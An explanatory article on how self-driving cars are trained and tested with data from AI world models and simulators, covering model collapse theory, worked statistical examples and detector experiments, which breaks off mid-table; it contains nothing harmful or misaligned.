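# Self-driving cars and other safety-critical systems trained on data generated by AI models: risks and validation

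## What kinds of machine-made data train a self-driving car?

Much of the software that turns a self-driving car's sensor readings into steering, braking and acceleration consists of neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. For a long time, test drivers recorded these examples on real roads, and annotators marked the cars, lanes and pedestrians by hand. Developers now use other neural networks to produce some of the recordings and labels. For example, a video generator can create footage of a snowy street, and a detection network can draw boxes around the cars and pedestrians in a recording.

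Machine-made data is usually called synthetic data, but that term covers kinds of data with different faults. Simulated data comes from a simulator whose physics and graphics people wrote by hand, as in a video game, while generated data comes from a trained AI model. If a simulated car brakes too sharply, an engineer can look for the line of code responsible, but the cause of the same error in generated data lies somewhere in the videos that trained the model, or in what those videos lacked. Generated data also brings a risk of model collapse, a loss of quality or variety that can occur when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models.

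### From the sensors to the brakes

When a pedestrian steps off the kerb thirty metres ahead of a robotaxi at dusk, the car's cameras record colour and detail, including the state of the traffic light. Lidar measures her distance by timing the return of laser pulses, which produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar measures how fast things move and works through rain and fog that block a camera's view. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that none of these sensors is enough on its own.

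Next, perception networks combine the readings into a list of objects, such as a pedestrian at a particular position, walking left at a particular speed. Prediction then estimates where she may be over the next few seconds, since she could carry on, stop or turn back. Planning uses those possibilities to choose a path and a speed for the car, and a controller converts the plan into pressure on the brakes. A mistake early in this chain affects the later steps. If perception misses the pedestrian, the planner will not slow the car for her.

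Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one network fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, while a second, which combines vision with language, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and propose paths for the car, and a separate validation layer checks each path before the car follows it. Other developers train a single network that turns pixels into driving commands. In either design, the policy is the part that turns what the vehicle senses into a planned path or control commands.

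### Four things a model can supply

Each stage of a self-driving system learns from a different kind of example, and AI models can now generate any of them: sensor data, labels, the behaviour of other road users, and the actions that the driving policy should copy.

Sensor data is the most obvious kind. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline at the chipmaker NVIDIA that starts from real drives. A language model rewrites each clip's caption for a different time of day or weather, and a video generator produces a new clip to match, keeping the road layout and traffic unchanged. One real drive yields seven variants, including night, snow and fog. A related model generates lidar readings, with fewer returning points when the prompt mentions rain.

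A perception network is trained with labels that mark what it should find in each image. In *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), NVIDIA's engineers labelled real recordings automatically, running a detector ten times per second of video to obtain boxes around vehicles and pedestrians, then filling in the frames between. For generated images, the boxes come first. The generator draws cars and people where the boxes are, and the same boxes then serve as the labels. This saves the cost of annotation, but it works only if the generator fills every box. If it leaves one empty, the perception network is trained to identify bare road as a car. Ren and colleagues had another AI model screen the clips for vanishing objects, distorted shapes and similar flaws, and it discarded 3% of them. Their published instructions told that model to judge the video alone, so it could not check whether each box contained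 an object.

A model can generate the behaviour of other road users even when the images don't come from a model. In World Engine, a system from the research group OpenDriveLab, one model varies how the traffic moves in real rare events. A separate engine then uses a reconstruction of the recorded scene to render what the car's sensors would have picked up.

The remaining kind is the "correct" action for a driving policy to imitate, which human drivers traditionally provided. Waymo now uses an automated critic to flag poor driving in its fleet's logs, generates better alternatives, and trains on those. It also trains large "teacher" models whose outputs become the targets for smaller "student" models, because the large ones cannot run fast enough on board. Waymo reports that its autonomous mileage far exceeds its manually driven mileage, so much of its real-world data records driving by earlier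 versions of its software.

### Why developers want roads that do not exist

Most serious accidents arise in situations that a fleet rarely encounters. American drivers crash about once every 535,000 miles, and 0.064% of those crashes involve a tree, according to figures that Wayve, a British developer, gave in the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. That works out to one collision with a tree in roughly 840 million miles, about four times the nearly 200 million autonomous miles that Waymo (2026) reported in February. A company that waits for such rare events on the road will collect very few, and it cannot ethically stage them with real pedestrians. Cost is also a concern, and *GAIA-2* (2025), a paper on one of Wayve's video generators, mentions both expense and safety.

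Hand-written simulators such as the open-source CARLA meet part of this need. The engineer knows where every object is and can repeat a scene exactly. But the images look artificial, and Ren and colleagues point out that each new rare scene takes labour to build. Reconstruction is a middle option, in which software turns a recorded drive into a three-dimensional scene and renders it from new angles. The images look real near the original route but degrade further from it, and changing the weather is hard.

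A generator isn't limited to the recorded route and can change nearly anything. But Ren and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on its training videos, where extreme weather and accidents are also scarce. These are the events developers most want it to generate. NVIDIA and Waymo both try to solve this by adapting a general video model to driving, on the theory that a model trained on many videos of storms and animals in other settings can place them on a road.

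In practice, the categories overlap. NVIDIA has adapted a version of OmniDreams to clean up blur and ghosting in reconstructed scenes, so the resulting images are based on recordings but partly generated.

### How a world model makes video

The generators in question are world models: models that predict how a scene will develop, usually as video, given what the vehicle does. A survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), gives the common formulation:

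p_θ(o_{t+1} | o_{≤t}, a_{≤t}, c)

Here o stands for observations such as camera images, a for the vehicle's actions, c for optional controls such as a text prompt, and θ for the model's trained parameters. The expression is a probability distribution over the next observation, given the controls and all the observations and actions so far. To make a video, the software repeatedly draws an observation from the distribution and adds it to the history.

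OmniDreams is a well-documented case, and it runs roughly like this:

1. The session begins with a single camera image and a text prompt that describes the light and the weather.
2. A simulator keeps a bare geometric record of the scene, with lines for lanes and crossings and a box for each road user. It moves the vehicle along its planned path and draws those lines and boxes as the car's camera would see them from there.
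3. The world model starts from random noise and removes it in two passes, steering the result towards the drawing, the prompt and its memory of earlier frames. It produces 8 frames at a time for one camera, or 16 for each of four cameras.
4. The policy receives the frames and returns a new path. The simulator updates its record, and the cycle starts again with the generated frames now part of the memory.

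In the second step, the world model determines what the pedestrian looks like, but the position of her box is set outside the model. In *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, other road users follow movements fixed in advance, for instance from a real recording, and only the car's own path comes from the policy. Photorealistic video of a pedestrian is therefore weak evidence that a real one would behave that way.

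Generating frames in batches also reduces responsiveness. At 30 frames per second, 16 frames last about half a second, and in NVIDIA's set-up the car cannot change its path until the next batch begins. A car at 50 km/h covers about seven metres in that time. Because each batch builds on earlier output, small flaws can also accumulate until the scene drifts. *HelloWorld* (2026), which describes another driving world model, counters this by adapting the model to video that it generated itself, and NVIDIA's engineers do something similar.

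### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test uses recorded data, so the system's actions don't affect what comes next. The engineer gives the policy a few seconds of a real drive and measures how far its predicted path lies from the one the human driver took. Ren and colleagues tested a policy this way on about 3,000 real clips. When trained on 135,000 real clips alone, it had an average error of 1.026 over a five-second horizon. With three generated clips for every real one, the error fell by about 5%, to 0.976. Because the test clips were real, the gain cannot come from testing the policy on generated data. But an open-loop test doesn't measure what happens after a mistake. If the policy drifts slightly left, the next recorded frame is still correctly centred, whereas a real car would be off-centre.

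In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it senses next. If the car brakes, the pedestrian approaches more slowly in the following frames, and if it doesn't, the test can end in a collision. OpenDriveLab's version runs for four seconds, and the car fails if it collides or leaves the road. World models can generate realistic camera images for these tests even when the car is far from any recorded route.

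Many of these loops are only partly closed. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tested a planner in a generated world, starting 1.2 seconds before each of 90 critical events. The other road users followed their recorded paths, so a pedestrian would not jump back from a car that failed to stop. To check the simulation, the researchers ran the human driver's recorded path through it, and that path completed all 90 events. This is good evidence that the generated world did not cause the planner's failures, but it does not show how people would have reacted to a different manoeuvre.

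### What developers disclose

The best-known system is the Waymo World Model, which Waymo announced in February 2026 and built on Genie 3, a general world model from its sister company Google DeepMind. DeepMind's researchers say in NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* that the model runs in real time at 24 frames per second and stays consistent for minutes. Waymo adapted Genie 3 to driving and trained it further to produce lidar readings alongside camera images. Engineers can control the car's actions, the layout of the scene, including how other road users behave, and, through text, the weather or the whole setting. The system can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. The demonstrations include a tornado, an elephant and a truck facing the wrong way.

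The announcement contains no measurements. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that there were no benchmark results or independent evaluations at the time, and none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. When Axios asked about realism for *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Waymo referred to internal benchmarks. Its competitor Waabi claimed a realism score of 99.7%, using its own method, which compares how its system drives in simulation and on the road. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Axios that the risks of relying on such data are not fully understood: "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?"

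Waymo seems to use generated video to train its cars as well as to test them. Its 2025 account calls simulation a tool for both, and describes a policy that learns inside the simulator by trial and error, with rewards and penalties. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) also describes the new worlds as training material for the driving software. Neither source gives the share of training that involves generated images. Some of the training in the simulator may involve no images, since the simulator also uses compact descriptions of a scene.

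NVIDIA documents the use of generated data in training much more fully. Ren and colleagues report the ratio of generated to real clips and the results for lane detection, object detection and path prediction, though for research models rather than software in cars on sale. OmniDreams, which NVIDIA trained on about 21,000 hours of driving from 15 countries, serves mainly as a closed-loop test for Alpamayo 1, the company's driving policy. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which announces a rival open model, points out that NVIDIA has published Alpamayo's weights but not the 80,000 hours of training data or the training recipe.

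In *GAIA-2*, Wayve lists training among the uses of generated data, but it presents the successor, GAIA-3, mainly as a testing tool. Wayve says early studies show simulated tests closely matching real driving, ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported. The company is also working with the University of Warwick on how to validate such models, which suggests that it considers the question open. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes closed-loop tests in which the Chinese carmaker feeds generated video from seven cameras to its own driving software. By contrast, comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance devices, has used a world model for training, running a driving policy inside it to teach the policy.

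A demonstration that includes a generated scene is weak evidence that the car can handle that scene. Waymo's February clips included a flooded cul-de-sac. In May, according to the Chinese trade column *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (DoNews, 2026), Waymo recalled about 3,800 robotaxis because some could not avoid standing water, and in June it recalled 3,871 that might drive into closed construction zones. The columnist warns against blaming world models for these problems. Missing the closure signs is a perception fault, while detecting them but giving priority to another hazard is a planning fault. The column offers no evidence that generated data caused either.

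## When does training on generated data make a model worse?

Generated data can make a model worse in two ways. When developers repeatedly train a generator on its own output, each generation adds its errors to those it inherited. A generator's faults can also carry over in a single step to a perception network or driving policy trained on its data. Researchers mostly use the term "model collapse" for the repeated loop, but some also use it for the single-step case, which partly explains why they disagree about how serious collapse is. Keeping the real data in the training set can stop a loop from degenerating, but it doesn't fix a generator that already draws cyclists badly.

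### How a generator loses the tail

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., Nature, 2024) gives the best-known account of how training on generated data makes a model worse. It studies a chain of models in which the first is trained on real data and each later one is trained on data generated by the model before it. Three kinds of error enter at each step.

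Sampling error is the main reason training on generated data can make a model worse. A finite dataset never exactly matches the distribution it was drawn from, and it may omit rare events entirely. This error would vanish with infinitely many samples.

Limited model capacity also causes error, because a model may be unable to represent the true distribution however much data it gets. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks. Suppose drivers at an amber light either brake hard or accelerate through. The fitted curve would show many drivers holding a steady speed, which few real drivers do.

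The last source is imperfect training. Even with unlimited data and capacity, training may produce a poor model, for instance because the objective rewards the wrong thing.

The generated dataset doesn't mark these errors, so the next model learns them and adds its own. In what the paper calls early collapse, the model loses information about the tail of the data, where the rare cases are. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and often has far less variety. Early collapse is more worrying for driving because average scores may barely change. A generator could still produce realistic commuter traffic after it has stopped producing children who run out between parked cars.

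The paper's main experiment is now mostly of historical interest. The researchers trained OPT-125m, a language model that was small even then, on Wikipedia text. They had it write continuations, trained the next model on those, and repeated the process. The first model had a perplexity of 34 (lower perplexity means a model predicts text better). Without any of the original text, later generations were 20 to 28 points worse. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original text each time, the loss was minor. By the ninth generation of one chain, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. Rare content from the original text disappeared, while later models increasingly produced erroneous sequences that the original model would almost never have written.

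### Two worked examples

The mechanism doesn't depend on language models. Suppose the gap that drivers leave to the car ahead follows a Gaussian, or bell curve, with variance σ². We draw n values from it and fit a new Gaussian by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. Then we draw n values from the new curve and fit again.

The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. That mean always sits in the middle of the sample, so the distances come out slightly too small. After g generations,

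expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^g × σ²

With n = 100, the expected variance shrinks by 1% per generation, and after 100 generations it is about 37% of the original (0.99^100).

The effect on the tail is much larger. With 37% of the original variance left, the standard deviation is about 60% of what it was. If the mean hasn't moved, a gap at least one original standard deviation above average becomes three times rarer, going from 16% of cases to 5%. A gap at least three original standard deviations above average becomes almost 4,000 times rarer, going from one case in 740 to one in about 2.8 million.

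Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias and keeps the *average* variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1 if the sample size stays fixed. Changes in variance multiply from one generation to the next, so a 10% rise and a 10% fall leave 99% of the original variance. Most chains therefore lose variance, while a few gain enough to keep the average constant. For n = 100, the median chain retains only about 36% of its variance after 100 generations, even with the correction.

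The second example is a single rare event, say a mattress falling off a truck, which occurs in one clip out of 10,000. A dataset of 10,000 clips should contain it once on average, but the chance that it contains none is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

A model that exactly reproduces the frequencies in its data would then give falling mattresses a probability of zero. Without new real data, so would every model after it. Even if the first dataset includes a falling mattress, the next one may not. The chance that the event has disappeared rises to 53% after two generations, 73% after five and 84% after ten. Shumailov and colleagues show that an event with original frequency q is eventually lost with probability 1 − q, which here is 99.99%.

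A real video generator that has seen mattresses and trucks separately may combine them and produce an event that its driving data never contained, such as a mattress falling off a truck. But that data doesn't determine how often the event should happen or how the mattress should bounce.

### Replacing real data or adding to it

Both examples assume that each generation discards all earlier data, but developers usually keep their old data. *Position* (2025), which lists eight definitions of model collapse from the literature, points out that many prominent studies make the same assumption and argues that it is unrealistic.

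In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained chains of models in which each model's output became training data for the next. They used small language models trained on children's stories, image generators trained on photographs of faces, and models that generate the shapes of drug molecules. When each generation's output replaced the earlier data, results got worse in all three cases. When the output was added to the earlier data, including the original real data, the language models' error stayed level or fell, and the molecule models' error stayed roughly level. The face models still got worse, but much more slowly.

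They also proved a bound for linear regression, building on *Model Collapse Demystified*, by Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe. The real labels follow a linear rule with d inputs, plus random noise of variance σ². Each generation fits a linear model, uses it to label n new examples, and adds fresh noise. Write E₁ = σ²d/(n − d − 1) for the error of the first model, which learns from real data only. After g generations the expected error is

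replacing: g × E₁

accumulating: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/g²) × E₁, which never exceeds (π²/6) × E₁, or about 1.64 × E₁

After 100 generations, the error has grown by a factor of 100 under replacement and 1.63 under accumulation. With accumulation, the data from generation g make up only 1/g of the total, so their noise shifts the fitted model 1/g as much as it would if they were used alone, and adds 1/g² as much to the squared error. The sum of these terms has a finite limit. If the developer discards the old data but generates a larger batch every time, the error still grows without limit, though only in proportion to the logarithm of g.

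The proof assumes that the model has the right form, so limited capacity doesn't affect the result. It also assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and at least d + 2 examples per generation.

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, found the same contrast for the Gaussian. If the samples accumulate, the expected variance settles at

σ² × sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

For n = 100, that is 98.4% of the original variance, however long the chain runs. (This uses the corrected variance estimate. Even with that correction, the variance still approaches zero when each generation's data replace the previous data.) They also tested a setup closer to what a company with a limited computing budget might use, in which all the data accumulate but each model trains on a random selection of constant size. Errors were higher than with full accumulation but lower than with replacement,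 and they usually levelled off.

These results suggest that runaway collapse is avoidable, but a model whose average error stays bounded can still lose rare cases. The face generator that Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained on accumulated data still produced men and women, but it no longer seemed to generate glasses or accessories. On a road, the equivalent details might be a wheelchair or a trailer behind a bicycle. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment, with another type of model and a much smaller dataset, in which quality fell quickly even though the data accumulated.

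### How one generation can pass on a bias

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) were much more pessimistic. In *Strong Model Collapse*, they concluded that one generated example in a thousand can be enough for collapse, meaning that enlarging the dataset stops improving the model. In their analysis, this can happen to a single model trained once on a mixture of real and generated data, without successive generations of models.

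Suppose that a share p of n examples is generated, and that the generated labels differ from the correct ones by an average squared gap of c², leaving random noise aside. For a linear model with d inputs and many examples, the error on real data is roughly

E ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second sets a floor on the error that only a smaller share of generated data or a better generator can lower.

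The size of the floor matters as much as its existence. The floor is 1% of c² when a tenth of the data is generated, and a millionth of c² when a thousandth is. If σ² and c² are both 1, a developer would need about a million examples per input before the smaller floor made up half the error. The one-in-a-thousand result is correct in the limit, but that share of generated data may be harmless in a dataset of realistic size.

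Dohmatob and colleagues then trained GPT-2, an early language model, on children's stories mixed with stories that another copy of GPT-2 had written. Even with a moderate share of generated text, the model improved more slowly as the amount of data grew. The researchers expect the improvement to plateau eventually, but they are extrapolating from the slowdown.

Three assumptions separate this work from that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues:

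- **What counts as failure.** Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error keeps growing relative to the first model. Dohmatob and colleagues compare the result with what the same amount of real data would have achieved.
- **The kind of error.** In the accumulation proof, every generation adds fresh random noise, which partly averages out. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the generated data have a fixed bias, and a larger sample only reproduces it more precisely.
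- **The amount of data.** In the accumulation proof, each generation adds a batch of the same size and the real data never grow. Dohmatob and colleagues let the whole dataset grow without limit at a constant mix.

The two results are compatible. A generator that learned from a limited set of real examples has a gap c² of about E₁, the error of the first model. If its output makes up nearly the whole dataset, the floor is also about E₁. The error stays bounded, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues found, but the model gets no better than the first one however much data the generator produces. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also describes how accumulation can add so much generated data that the final model does worse than one trained on real data alone. *Context Collapse* (2026), which surveys this literature, concludes that careful accumulation avoids catastrophe but that generated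 data still hinder scaling.

The formula also suggests that generated data should help when real data are scarce, because the first term then dominates and extra examples reduce it even if they are slightly wrong. The bias dominates once real data are plentiful. Kazdan and colleagues found this pattern when they fine-tuned a language model of two billion parameters to follow instructions. Adding around 1,000 generated examples improved the model when there were 1,024 real examples or fewer. With more real examples, generated ones almost always made it worse, and purely real datasets beat mixed ones that contained ten times as many real examples.

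That threshold won't carry over to driving. Adding generated clips to 135,000 real ones still improved the driving policy that Ren and colleagues tested. Driving scenes vary far more than short written answers, so even 135,000 clips may count as scarce data. Their generator also began as a general video model, so it may have added information about night and snow that the real clips lacked. The theory of collapse mostly leaves this out, because its generators learn only from earlier data in the chain.

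A video generator can bias training data even when models aren't repeatedly trained on earlier models' output. If the generator adds falling rain but leaves out the reflections on wet asphalt, those reflections will be missing even from a million clips. A chart of model quality over successive generations would show nothing unusual.

### Does driving have such a loop?

Driving models are better protected from collapse than models trained on web text in one respect, because test fleets keep recording new real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites earlier work in which regularly adding such data prevented collapse, and a company that records every day is in a fairly similar position.

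New real recordings keep ordinary traffic accurate, but they do much less for the rare events that developers most want to generate. For those events, the absolute number of new recordings matters. The mattress, for example, appears in one real clip out of 10,000. If it is lost and a developer adds 10,000 new real clips in each round, it has a 63% chance of reappearing in any given round. With 1,000 new clips, the chance is just under 10%, so the developer would wait about ten rounds on average. Many serious events are rarer still. If an event happens once in a billion miles on average, a fleet that drives 200 million miles has about an 82% chance of never recording it.

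Generated material can also enter a driving dataset unintentionally, for example through pretraining. The general video models that NVIDIA and Waymo adapt to driving may have learned partly from web video of unknown origin, including the output of older generators. Shumailov and colleagues warn of this problem in text, where they see no clear way to track generated content at scale. How much it affects video is an open question. Further training on real drives should correct inherited faults in ordinary scenes, but it is less likely to correct faults in scenes such as tornadoes, which real drives rarely capture.

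Generated data can also enter training through the company's own archive. If an engineer labels partly generated scenes as real drives, such as NVIDIA's cleaned-up reconstructions, the next model trains on the generated pixels as if they were sensor readings. Good records of each scene's origin would prevent this, and *Context Collapse* lists filtering by origin among the countermeasures.

Generated labels can also make a model worse, even when every image is real. For example, a large teacher network might label a fleet's recordings and a student network learn from those labels, with an improved student becoming the next teacher. New recordings don't correct the teacher's mistakes, because an image of a pedestrian doesn't come with the correct bounding box. If the teacher misses people in wheelchairs, its labels for each new batch of real video will miss them too.

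The driving in the training data can also come from a model, as it does in most of Waymo's logs. The sensors and other road users are real, but a trained policy chooses the car's actions, and nearly all of the recorded drives end safely. A policy trained on these logs learns to imitate earlier policies. Waymo's automated critic counteracts this if it detects the poor driving.

The critic is an example of a more general defence. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* finds that repeated retraining doesn't cause collapse if an outside verifier, either a person or a better model, checks the generated data. The verifier adds information that the retraining loop would otherwise lack. Amin and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, report that language models improve more when labelling effort goes to the hardest examples.

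### DriveDreamer-RSI: three rounds of targeted generation

*DriveDreamer-RSI* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, November 2026), from Tsinghua University and the company GigaAI, applies both ideas to driving. The researchers describe their system as recursive self-improvement, which sounds like the kind of loop that, according to collapse theory, can make a model worse. The system trains a detector to find objects in 3D from six cameras, using nuScenes, a public dataset with 700 training scenes and 150 validation scenes.

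Each round goes as follows:

1. The researchers run the detector on the validation scenes, pick the 75 on which it does worst, and note up to four weak categories in each, such as motorcycles.
2. For each of these, software finds 16 clips from the *training* scenes with a similar layout and similar movement of the car, which makes 1,200 clips to edit.
3. An AI agent based on GPT-6 edits the opening image of each clip. It can change the weather or have an image model, Seedream 5.0 Pro, insert objects. Another model then locates what Seedream actually drew, and the software fits a 3D box to it.
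4. A driving video generator turns the edited image into a labelled clip.
5. The detector trains on all the real data plus the generated clips from every round so far. The agent receives written advice based on which edits worked and which ones helped the detector.

The main comparisons use mAP and NDS, two standard scores for 3D detection in which higher is better:

| Training data | Generated frames per real frame | mAP | NDS |
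|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0 | 39.82 | 48.56 |
| Real, plus regenerated versions of the training scenes | 0.94 | 41.89 | 51.61 |
| Real, plus targeted clips from round 1 | 0.17 | 44.17 | 53.98 |
| Real, plus targeted clips from all three rounds | 0.48 | 45.98 | 55.74 |

The score rose in every round, but this is weak evidence against model collapse, because the system doesn't contain the loop that causes it. The detector's results determine which scenes to generate, but its output never becomes training data. Yao and colleagues don't report retraining the video generator on its own clips either, so its errors in round one don't make round two worse. The real data also stay in the training set throughout. Even with such a loop, three rounds would be too few to reveal much collapse. In the Gaussian example with 100 samples, the expected variance falls by only 3% over three generations,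 even when each generation's sample replaces the previous one.

Bicycles, motorcycles and construction vehicles have the fewest labelled boxes in the training scenes. Regenerating all of those scenes barely improved detection of motorcycles and construction vehicles and made it worse for bicycles, while targeted generation improved all three. This fits the theory, since a generator that reproduces the original scenes also reproduces their shortage of bicycles. The agent adds bicycles on purpose, using knowledge from models trained on other data.

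Those outside models can introduce their own faults. In a side experiment, the agent had to plan all its edits at once and got no feedback. In 117 of 1,248 attempted insertions (about 9%), the system accepted an image that hadn't changed at all. Each of these could leave a labelled box around nothing, the kind of one-off bias that more data won't remove. In the full system, the agent sees failed edits and can try again.

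The gain of 6.16 mAP points over real data alone may be overstated because the same 150 validation scenes were used to select the targets and to compute the final scores. No validation image entered the training set, but the agent generated training data modelled on the scenes where the detector had failed, and its written advice also drew on validation results. The regenerated scenes did not have this advantage, so the margin of 4.09 points over them may also be overstated. Their own gain of about 2 points over real data is cleaner evidence that the generated video helps.

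Every detector also trained for 24 passes through its data, so those with more data probably had more training steps. The extra steps could explain some of the gain over real data alone, but not the lead over the regenerated scenes, which added about twice as many frames. Yao and colleagues could settle the larger doubt by choosing targets from half of the validation scenes and scoring the detector on the other half.

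## Do generated images and machine-made labels improve or harm what the car sees?

Generated images can improve a perception network, but the gain shrinks when the network is compared with one trained for just as long on real data alone. Most of the tests also cover only common vehicles. Machine-made labels let developers use far more real recordings than people could annotate. The main danger of these labels is that a network trained on them tends to miss whatever the labelling model missed, and test results won't show this if the same model also labels the test recordings.

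Most of the evidence comes as mAP and NDS scores. Under the rules of the nuScenes dataset, a detection counts as correct if its centre lies within a set distance of a labelled object of the same class. A detector that reports only what it is sure of will miss many objects, while one that reports everything will raise false alarms. Average precision (AP) sums up this trade-off for one class, and mAP is its mean over ten classes and four distances, from half a metre to four metres. NDS also takes into account how well the detector describes the objects it finds:

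NDS = ½ × mAP + ½ × (average accuracy of position, size, orientation, speed and state)

"State" here means, for instance, whether a car is parked or moving. Both scores run from 0 to 100. mAP weights every class equally, so traffic cones count as much as pedestrians, and it ignores objects outside the ten classes.

### Equal training time

DriveDreamer-RSI's detectors probably took more training steps when they had more data, and a similar problem affects much of the earlier work. Researchers often trained one detector on generated data and then on real data, and compared it with another trained only on the real data. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* that this gives the first detector twice as many epochs, or passes through the training data.

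Zeng and colleagues also doubled the training of the real-data detector, to match the detectors that used generated data. Its score on nuScenes rose from 34.5 to 38.4 mAP, above the 35.4 to 38.1 scored by detectors trained with data from five earlier generators. Those five detectors outscored the real-data detector only when it had less training.

Three of the five generators' scores are harder to compare with the real-data detector's. WoVoGen's covers only cars, trucks and buses. DriveDreamer and MagicDrive have an NDS almost 11 points below that of the real-data detector, although their mAP is at most three points lower, which suggests that their scores come from different detectors. The best evidence therefore comes from Panacea, at 37.1 mAP, and SubjectDrive, at 38.1. Neither did much harm, but longer training on real data could match any benefit they provided.

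Zeng and colleagues then added 420 samples from their own system, Dream4Drive, to the 28,130 real ones, which barely changed the length of training. mAP rose from 34.5 to 36.1 in the shorter run and from 38.4 to 38.7 in the longer one. The second gain may be due to chance, since mAP varied by up to 0.2 points when they repeated a higher-resolution version of the experiment with other scenes chosen for editing.

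At the higher resolution, the gain was clearer:

| Training length | Real data only (mAP) | Real data plus pasted objects | Real data plus Dream4Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.1 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
| Doubled | 42.2 | 42.9 | 43.6 |
| Tripled | 43.1 | 43.1 | 44.5 |

Dream4Drive still led by 1.4 points when training was three times as long. But doubling the length of training on real data alone added 6.1 points, more than the edited clips added at any training length.

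### Why precise placement helped

Dream4Drive starts with a real clip from six cameras. Software estimates the scene's depth, surface angles and edges, then renders a 3D model of an object, such as a bus, at a chosen position from each camera's viewpoint. A video generator redraws the clip around the bus and adds shadows and reflections. Many earlier generators received only a box or a map of the scene from above, so the generator determined the shape and exact pose of the bus. In Dream4Drive, the label and the rendered bus come from the same 3D position, so they should match closely.

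The pasted objects in the table help to separate the effect of placement from that of realism. Zeng and colleagues put rendered objects into the images without using a generator to blend them in. With normal training, this alone produced 4.0 of the 4.6 mAP points gained, so accurate placement and the new object positions explain most of the benefit. When training was three times as long, pasted objects no longer raised mAP. Realistic lighting seems to matter more when the detector has had time to learn what the added objects look like.

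The added objects also have to appear in new places. Zeng and colleagues conclude that repeating the original layouts doesn't improve detection. Inserting distant objects worked better than inserting close ones (40.5 against 39.7 mAP), probably because a nearby object hides other things from the camera.

Adding more edited samples did not help. The 420 samples came from seven scenes. When Zeng and colleagues edited 35 scenes instead, the score with doubled training fell from 43.6 to 42.3, almost exactly what real data achieved alone. They suggest that too many unusual scenes dilute the ordinary ones. But with the same ten objects per scene, the edited samples would make up only about 7% of the data, so dilution seems a weak explanation. A consistent fault in the edited clips would also do more damage as their share grew. Variety was more useful than volume, as adding 420 versions with changed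 conditions, such as rain or darkness, raised the score to 44.2.

### Rain, fog and darkness

The case for generated data is stronger where real recordings are scarce. Ren and colleagues trained a lane detector on 2,000 real clips, with and without generated variants of the same drives. They scored it with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of lanes found with the share of reported lanes that exist. Adding the variants raised F1 from 0.458 to 0.506 in rain, from 0.524 to 0.573 in fog and from 0.547 to 0.581 at night. With 20,000 real clips, the relative gain in fog shrank from 9.4% to 2.4%.

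As a control in the lane experiment, Ren and colleagues also trained detectors on clips altered with Albumentations, a library of ordinary image filters that imitate rain, fog and darkness. The ratios of altered to real clips were the same, so these detectors presumably had the same amount of extra training. The filters produced about half of the gain. The other half is better evidence that a video generator adds something that ordinary filters can't.

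The object detection experiment by Ren and colleagues had no such control. They trained each camera detector for 12 epochs, adding generated clips to the real ones in every epoch. With equal numbers of real and generated clips, the detector apparently trained on twice as many clips as the one trained only on real clips. Its score, a version of AP that tolerates errors in distance, rose from 0.299 to 0.337 overall and from 0.265 to 0.308 in fog, or about four points on a scale of 100. In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, doubling the training on real data alone raised mAP by 3.9 points. The detectors, datasets and scores differ, but extra training could plausibly account for much of the gain.

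These results also provide little evidence about rare objects. Ren and colleagues scored the camera detector only on vehicles, and a car in fog is still a common object, even though fog is a rare condition. They scored a lidar detector on cars, buses and trucks. It improved on buses, from 0.225 to 0.248, but got slightly worse on cars, from 0.402 to 0.399. The paper also includes a test on scenes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users, where about 2% of targeted generated clips reduced the error in the car's predicted path by roughly a tenth. However, that test measures where the policy would drive, not whether the detector found more people.

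### Replacing every real image

Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, went further and removed all real images from a detector's training set. They began with 134 clips recorded in two South Korean districts for which a detailed simulator already existed. For each clip, software located the drive on the simulator's map, replaced each recorded vehicle with the most similar 3D model in a library, and aligned the virtual cameras with the real ones. This produced pairs of images, one recorded and one rendered, of nearly the same scene. They then trained a generator on these pairs to turn the simulator's renderings into photorealistic images.

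The researchers kept the number of training frames fixed and replaced real frames with generated counterparts in steps:

| Share of real frames | mAP on real test images |
|---|---|
| 100% | 37.59 |
| 90% | 37.67 |
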